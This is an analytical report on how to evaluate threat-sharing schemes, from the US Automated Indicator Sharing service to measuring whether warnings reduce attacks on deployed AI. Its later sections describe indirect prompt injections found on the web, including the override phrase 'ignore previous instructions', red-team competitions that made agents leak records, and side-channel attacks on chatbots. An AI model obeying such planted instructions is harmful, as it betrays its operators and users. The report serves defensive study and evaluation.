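
### Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free US government service, created in 2016, that passes threat indicators between computers in real time. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed it several times. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* covers the September 2024 audit, in which the inspector general criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit participants. CISA had stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without explanation.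 The figures below come from the 2025 audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Most of the fall in volume came from one federal agency, which stopped contributing because of security concerns about the transfer. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a security platform that supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection and 83% in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total may well count the same ones twice. All other participants together contributed around 1.5 million.

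The volume of sharing is a poor measure of its usefulness. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) drew on interviews with eight participating organisations, which said most indicators lacked the context they needed to act. An address might arrive with no explanation of why it was bad or whether it was still in use. Some indicators were false alarms, including addresses already known to be harmless, and a firm that blocked those could cut off its own customers or suppliers. The auditors also couldn't confirm CISA's claim that sharing had grown by 162%.

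The participants who responded to the 2025 audit were more positive, calling the service useful and effective. But the auditors had approached 135 participants, and only ten replied, none of them federal. Organisations that find the service useless may be less likely to reply.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $9,500 per participant in 2024. CISA officials told the auditors that members' main difficulty was picking out what mattered to their own industry, rather than the volume of data. In 2024 CISA stopped sharing classified indicators through a related channel because it had decided that they cost more than "any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that nobody had counted the successes. According to MeriTalk, the Government Accountability Office has also asked CISA to assess whether its mix of sharing methods is the best one and whether to retire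 any of them.

### What threat feeds miss

Companies also get threat indicators from paid or free lists, usually called feeds. A team led by Vector Guo Li compared dozens of feeds in 2019 and found that most had little in common. In 2020 Xander Bouwman and colleagues examined two leading commercial vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, the vendors' indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it about a month later on average.

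Such a small overlap could mean that vendors miss most of the addresses a group uses. Suppose two vendors each list 1,000 of a group's addresses and have 40 in common. If each list is a random sample of all the group's addresses, each vendor has found 4% of the other's sample, and so presumably about 4% of the total. The group would then have about 25,000 addresses, and a customer who bought both feeds would know fewer than 2,000 of them. Real lists aren't random samples, because vendors watch different customers and regions, and some entries are mistakes. But the overlap is low enough that any single feed gives a poor picture of what attackers are doing.

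That supports sharing, since organisations that see different things have more to tell one another. It also weighs against relying on lists of addresses, because an attacker who changes servers every week will have stopped using an address by the time others receive it a month later.

### Why firms hold back

Economists had expected the uneven contributions that the auditors found in AIS. In a model published in 2003 by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, firms that share security information can reach the same level of protection for less money, but each firm would prefer to receive information without giving any.

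Suppose two banks each discover a different attack. Reporting it costs a bank $20,000, counting the writing, the legal review and the risk of embarrassment, and saves the other bank $50,000. If both report, each gains $30,000. If only one does, it loses $20,000 and the other gains $50,000. Each bank saves $20,000 by staying silent, whatever the other does, so if both consider only this exchange, neither will report and neither will gain anything.

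Repeating the exchange can change the result. If the banks expect to trade reports every month, and each stops when the other does, a bank that stays silent this month gains $50,000 once and then nothing. Let *q* be the chance each month that the exchange continues. A bank that keeps reporting can expect a total of $30,000 / (1 − *q*), which exceeds $50,000 when *q* is above 0.4. Two banks that know each other can probably keep the exchange going that reliably. In a scheme with 300 members, hardly anyone notices who is silent, and a bank that stopped reporting in response would also punish the members that still report.

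Some contributors lose nothing overall by sharing. Security companies can use their reports as advertising, which may explain why they supply so much of the material. Schemes can also make reporting less risky, for instance by removing the sender's name or offering legal protection, or limit what they send to members who never contribute. Such limits can keep warnings from small organisations, which need them most but often have nothing new to report.

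In the model by Gordon and his colleagues, each firm spends less on its own security when sharing makes protection cheaper. Total security can still rise, but it can fall if firms cut their spending too far. If evaluators asked members only whether they had saved money, they could mistake a fall in protection for a success.

### From patching to fewer break-ins

The experiments provide good evidence that a specific warning to the right person changes what that person does. However, they measured repairs, not whether attackers broke into fewer of the warned organisations.

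Repairs can be incomplete. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 60% of the operators who fixed any of their affected machines fixed all of them. After Heartbleed, only about 10% of the popular websites known to be vulnerable replaced their security certificates within a month, and 14% of those that did kept the same secret key. A scan would have recorded those servers as patched, but anyone who had copied the key could still impersonate the site. In a study of hijacked websites that Google had flagged, more than 12% were hijacked again within 30 days because their owners had not fixed the original weakness.

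Even when firms fix a flaw completely, attackers may just move on to other firms. Suppose 1,000 firms have a flaw, a warning gets 130 of them to fix it, and a criminal group has the staff to rob 50 firms. The group can still find 50 among the other 870, so the warning protects the firms that fixed the flaw but doesn't reduce the number of robberies. If the attack is automated and hits every vulnerable firm, the same warning prevents 130 break-ins. Researchers who record only patching can't tell these cases apart.

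### What should carry over to AI

The best-supported finding is that a warning works better when it goes straight to the operator and names the operator's own system. The maker of a hosted AI model is well placed to send one, because it knows its customers and can often see which of them have connected the model to outside tools. Nobody has a list of users for a model that anyone can download. Outsiders also can't scan the internet for a company's internal assistant, as they did for servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, so they would have to send a general warning and hope that the affected operators realised it applied to them.

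There is much less evidence about warnings that come without a patch, as many warnings about AI do. The Heartbleed researchers excluded devices that owners probably couldn't patch, and CISA adds a flaw to its list only if the flaw has a CVE number and a remedy. The study and the list would both exclude a jailbreak that still sometimes works after the model's maker has applied its best fix.

The closest parallel is the experiment with firewalls and control systems, where operators could often solve the problem by changing a setting. A firm can respond to a prompt injection in much the same way, by blocking outside images or removing the assistant's access to email. By analogy, a direct warning with clear steps might prompt two or three times as many firms to act as would without one, but still only a small minority within two weeks. The response could be weaker, because closing an accidental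 opening in a firewall has little downside, while an assistant without access to email is less useful.

Hosted models have a large advantage over ordinary software because the vendor can fix a flaw without customers installing anything. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak this way, so it avoided the problem that dominates the research on notification, which is that many machines stay unpatched. For flaws of this kind, Arora's finding that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster is more relevant than the experiments with operators.

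Incentives will probably matter as much as they did for the servers used to flood others. A deployer has a strong reason to act if its assistant leaks its own price list, but is more likely to ignore a warning that its chatbot gives strangers dangerous instructions, because it may lose nothing when that happens. Model makers could switch off a risky connection until the customer changes its settings, as the internet provider did, though they would risk losing customers to a less strict competitor.

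Lists of indicators should transfer least well to AI, because attackers can replace prompts and accounts even more easily than servers. But the low overlap between threat feeds strengthens the case for AI companies to compare what they see. Free-riding may also be less of a problem at first, because the Frontier Model Forum's agreement includes only six companies, so a member that shares nothing is fairly easy to notice. That will become harder if many more join.

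## Measuring whether sharing reduces attacks on deployed AI

No published study seems to show that a portal, catalogue or sharing scheme has reduced attacks on AI systems in use. Three searches of the preprint archive arXiv found none. They covered papers from 2025 onwards on the effect of sharing, shared attack signatures, and warnings to operators of exposed AI servers. They did not cover news reports or company websites, so an evaluation may exist elsewhere, although anyone running a successful scheme would have every reason to publicise the result.

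Researchers have paid more attention to how sharing works than to whether it reduces attacks. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes turning a malicious prompt into a fingerprint, so that one service can warn another without revealing a user's text. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a digitally signed feed of attack patterns, so recipients can check where it came from. The paper mentions only one such feed in use for language models, from the open-source project prompt-shield. A research agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Such rankings reflect what people expect sharing to achieve, since nobody has measured the benefit.

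### Attacks outside the laboratory

Finding out whether attacks have fallen requires first knowing how common they are. The web is the easiest place to look. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" at 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. The other 12,075 were injections, which appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

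The researchers added more injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's hidden instructions. Nearly 8,900 were meant to disrupt the AI, mostly with instructions to produce rubbish such as random numbers, and about 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a person. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors. Website operators had planted almost four-fifths of the injections on their own sites, many of them to protect their work.

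The injections also seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text. Another 654 runs ended in errors, largely because the page was too long for the model, so they aren't evidence that the models resisted the injections. Summarising is also a fairly safe task, and an agent that can send emails or spend money might behave differently.

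A search for known phrases misses injections written in other languages or in unfamiliar wording. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections that such a search could easily miss. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, and it can miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Most importantly, it contains no private emails or shared documents, which carried the hidden instructions in EchoLeak and in the engineering firm example.

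Google ran a similar search on several monthly editions of Common Crawl, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, and a few crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. Both scans counted planted text, so they can't show whether a real assistant read it.

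Decoys, or honeypots, come closer to recording attackers' behaviour. They imitate real systems but have no legitimate users. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis set up four decoys that looked like servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. In 84 days, from June to September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only for the software version or details of the available models. Most of the prompts were simple sums, greetings and similar tests, probably sent to check that the server worked. But some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners, read password files or set up a model that would beg its users for bitcoin.

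The total number of requests depends heavily on how the researchers set up the decoys. The two decoys in a commercial cloud received 3.3 times as many requests as the two on a university network. A single address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, while a typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy. Some of the visitors were probably legitimate research scanners. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but the decoys didn't read emails or web pages, so attackers had no ordinary way to attempt it.

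Surveys and incident counts cover the organisations themselves. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a 2026 IBM report in which incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches. That share would also rise if other breaches became rarer, and an incident can involve a model without being an attack on it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that prompt injection, by contrast, was too rare in OWASP's public incident records to reach the top ten on numbers alone.

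A survey of a broad sample of organisations avoids the bias of press reports. The UK's science and technology department (DSIT) questioned businesses and charities between August and December 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). According to a summary on a business advice website, *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security measures for its risks. These figures indicate how many firms are unprepared, but not how often AI is attacked. The survey also misses breaches that victims don't notice. It found that 69% of large businesses and 42% of the smallest reported a breach of some kind, a difference that may be partly because large firms are better at detecting breaches.

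### Why a success rate is not a frequency

Test results are far more common than field data and look much more alarming. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 60,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

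Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate of a little over 3%. Zou and colleagues report 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, and a participant could make many attempts in one session. The rate was 27.1% of sessions for indirect prompt injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The researchers then retried 4,700 of the best attacks. With one attempt, most models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and with ten attempts they did so in nearly all of them. All of these figures are correct, but a reader needs to know what each one is a percentage of.

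None of them gives the number of attacks that succeed against real systems in a year. That number is the year's attempts multiplied by the success rate, and a competition helps estimate only the rate. Suppose two firms use the same assistant, and each attack on it has a 3% chance of success. A laboratory test would give both firms the same score, but if one faces a single attempt a year, it can expect a successful attack about once in 33 years, while a firm facing 1,000 attempts can expect about 30 every year.

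The rate may not apply outside competitions either. Competitors win prizes for success, get immediate feedback and can keep trying without risking arrest. A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also showed attackers the whole conversation and told them exactly which action to trigger. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to attacks of this kind "rather than real-world attack frequencies".

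The later contest's overall success rate is also about 3%, but its models and settings were different, and an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count. The similar rates therefore don't show that security stayed the same. The contest has since become a regular event, with six rounds by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its organisers plan to use new settings and the latest models in each round. This keeps the test relevant, but a falling success rate could mean that the models had improved, the tasks were harder or the entrants were less skilled.

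### Why more reports may not mean more attacks

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it goes wrong, and what share of the failures people report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends estimating use and harm separately. Suppose use grows by half, the risk per use falls by a fifth, and the share of incidents reported grows by half. Recorded incidents then rise by 80% (1.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8), even though each use has become safer.

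The UK's Office for National Statistics reports that about 12% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in September 2023 and about 35% did in June 2026. If the risk to each business using AI had stayed the same, incidents would have nearly tripled. They would probably have risen further, because a firm that once tried a chatbot may now have AI agents reading its mail.

Changes in reporting can have an even larger effect. The framework's case study concerns chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, which is a safety problem rather than an attack. The AI Incident Database contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations for 2025 was between about 10,000 and 110,000. Three of the 2025 entries each summarised many cases, and one of those drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. One company's disclosure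 can therefore add more cases to the estimate than all the cases journalists have found. A company that improves its detection will also report more incidents, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out.

Sharing schemes are hard to evaluate because a good warning also teaches people to recognise attacks. Suppose a warning prevents 3% of incidents but raises the share that victims notice from 25% to 30%. Recorded incidents would rise by 16%, and the scheme would appear to have increased incidents.

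### How many deployers a study would need

The following figures are invented. A scheme sends out a warning about a new prompt injection, and 40% of deployers see it. The warning applies to half of the deployers who see it, half of those act on it, and their countermeasure stops 30% of attacks. If all deployers face the same risk, incidents fall by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. The product is small even though none of the four figures is especially pessimistic.

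Now suppose that 4% of deployers have an incident in an ordinary year. A study compares a group that gets the warning with one that doesn't. The number of deployers it needs in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the incident rate without the warning and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so if the warning did nothing, chance alone would produce an apparent effect one time in 20. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study would detect a real effect of the given size four times out of five.

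Detecting a fall from 4% to 3%, a reduction of a quarter, takes 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.01², or about 5,300 deployers per group. The invented warning reduces the rate by only 3% of its value, from 4% to 3.88%. Detecting that takes about 410,000 deployers per group, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| What the study tries to detect | Deployers needed per group |
|---|---|
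| Incident rate falls from 4% to 3% | about 5,300 |
| Incident rate falls from 4% to 3.88%, as in the example | about 410,000 |
| Incident rate falls from 4% to 3.4%, because the study includes only affected deployers and all of them see the warning | about 15,500 |
| Share of deployers that have made the recommended change rises from 10% to 20% | about 200 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. If victims notice only a quarter of incidents, the recorded rate falls to 1%, and a study would need about 1.7 million deployers per group to detect a 3% reduction. The formula also treats incidents as independent, but a single campaign may hit hundreds of firms that use the same product.

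A scheme with 300 members therefore can't establish from its members' incidents whether a typical warning works. Such a warning could still easily justify the cost of an email, because a 3% reduction among 100,000 deployers with a 4% incident rate would prevent 120 incidents a year. But neither a scheme nor its critics should judge it by whether its members had a good or bad year. A scheme can instead test whether people act on a warning, which takes only a few hundred deployers (last row of the table), and use separate tests to measure how well the action works.

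### Designs that could work

**Randomised order of warnings.** Researchers could repeat the Heartbleed experiment on some AI systems that are visible from the internet. Elzer and colleagues cite a search engine that lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers. Researchers could warn a random half of the owners, scan again after a week and then warn the rest. They would learn how many owners had secured their servers, but not how many had been attacked.

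The Frontier Model Forum has too few members to randomise companies, but it could randomise attacks instead. The competition organisers already do much of the necessary work by giving each participating lab the successful attacks on its own models. With 400 attacks on one model, for example, they could send the lab a random 200 at once, test the updated model against both sets, and send the other 200 six weeks after the first. If 10% of the shared attacks still worked, compared with 40% of the withheld ones, sharing would probably explain the difference. If the withheld attacks also failed, the shared attacks might have helped the lab fix a general weakness, or the lab might have made an unrelated improvement. Comparing the results with those of a second model whose maker had received no attacks would help to separate these explanations.

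Withholding a warning needs justification. A delay of a few weeks is easier to defend when the attack isn't yet circulating and the scheme can't contact everybody at once anyway. If criminals are already using the attack, everyone should get the warning immediately.

**Staggered membership.** A scheme that can't admit all its applicants at once could admit them in random order and compare new members with those still waiting. Suppose that over a year the incident rate rises from 4% to 4.4% among members and from 4% to 5% among waiting applicants. Membership would be associated with a rate 0.6 percentage points lower, even though the rate rose in both groups. Without random order, the firms with the best security teams would probably join first, and their skill would make the scheme look more effective than it is.

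Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, shows how to make such a comparison without randomisation, though the paper is about ordinary software and access to an AI model rather than a sharing scheme. It compares 13 large US firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian technology firms that couldn't use the model. Mosk checked whether the groups had followed similar trends beforehand. A second comparison, with other non-Chinese firms, stops in May 2026 because the project's expansion in June may have included some of those firms.

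The results also show why a sharing scheme would give the wrong impression if it announced only a fall in the percentage of flaws exploited. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited didn't change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves even though no attack has been prevented. Mosk reasonably concludes that the firms found flaws before attackers did, and exploitation might have risen without the model.

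Comparing members with non-members can also hide a scheme's benefits, particularly for AI. If a member reports an attack and the model's maker fixes its hosted service, every customer benefits, including those outside the scheme. Members and non-members would then have the same incident rate, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the scheme had done nothing. Comparing customers of different model makers would then be more informative.

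A tester can measure an alert's effect by planting harmless prompt injections in a deployer's documents or emails, with the deployer's permission, before the alert and again afterwards. A successful injection might make the assistant fetch an image from the tester's server. If the alert reduced the success rate from 20% to 14%, about 610 independent attempts in each round would be enough to detect the change. Attempts against one deployer aren't independent, so the tester should spread them over many. The tester should also test some deployers twice without sending them the alert, because a routine model update could also lower the success rate.

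The second round should include reworded attacks as well as exact copies. A deployer can within minutes block the sentence quoted in the alert, and would then pass a test that used only that sentence. Most of the defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested failed once attackers adapted to them.

**Time to mitigation** is the time between a warning and an effective response. For ordinary software, it ends with a patch. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the makers. For flaws that makers fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. For a weakness in a model, a scheme has to choose an end point, such as the day when a fixed set of attacks and their variants succeeds less than 1% of the time.

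A measure of how long providers take to fix a flaw also has to count those that never respond. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a way to infer the subject of an encrypted chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the data packets. The researchers notified 28 providers, starting in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while others declined or didn't answer. The median time for those four would be two to three months. If they were the only ones to act, there would be no median for all 28, because more than half would still have the weakness. For *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of AI email agents, researchers contacted 67 vendors. Of these, 22 acknowledged the problem, and the flaws were still unfixed at publication.

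**Recurrence of a catalogued attack.** A scheme can also record how often an attack succeeds again after members have been warned about it. Each attack has to be defined narrowly, since almost any attack on a chatbot would count as a recurrence of "prompt injection". Attackers reuse specific wording. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their collection. Of the affected Common Crawl pages with an available copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection. If such a template still works on members' systems six months after an alert, the members probably haven't acted on it. If the successes stop, members may have fixed the problem or attackers may have moved on, so recurrence is best read together with planted tests.

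### What a scheme should publish

A small scheme can collect most of the following without a research budget.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Affected deployers that opened the warning, divided by all affected deployers | Counting every subscriber, including those the warning doesn't concern |
| Speed | Median time from the first report to the warning | Leaving out reports that never led to a warning |
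| Action | Share of affected recipients that changed a setting, product or model, compared with a group warned later | Relying on the recipients who answer a questionnaire |
| Time to mitigation | Time until the attack falls below a stated success rate | Leaving out those who never responded |
| Test results | Success rates before and after, with the number of attempts and who made them | Repeating only the attacks quoted in the warning |
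| Recurrence | Repeat successes of a specific attack per 1,000 deployers | Treating a broad category as one attack |
| Incidents | Confirmed incidents per 1,000 deployers, with attempts and accidents listed separately | Changes in detection, or in who reports |
| False alarms | Warnings withdrawn or corrected, and legitimate work they blocked | Counting only complaints |

Publishing these figures as totals for the whole scheme would not reveal a working attack, and would identify a member only if the scheme had very few. In that case, the scheme can combine several years or give the figures to an independent auditor. It should also state in advance what result would lead it to change or close a channel. Otherwise its managers can call any change in the number of reports a success, by attributing a rise to greater trust or a fall to greater safety.

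A scheme that only collects information about attacks usually reports totals that can hardly go down, such as entries, members, downloads and indicators shared. Its operators can't name a warning that led somebody to change a system, and they don't ask recipients afterwards. Its entries don't show when anyone last checked whether the attack still works. One or two contributors supply most of the material, as happened with the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing, and nobody would notice if the other participants stopped reading it.

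A large collection may do harm if people use it carelessly. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more prompt injections left AI agents easier to hijack. A bigger collection can consist largely of one attack, reworded slightly. A scheme that holds 10,000 prompts should therefore publish how many distinct methods they represent and how many of those still work on the systems its members use.
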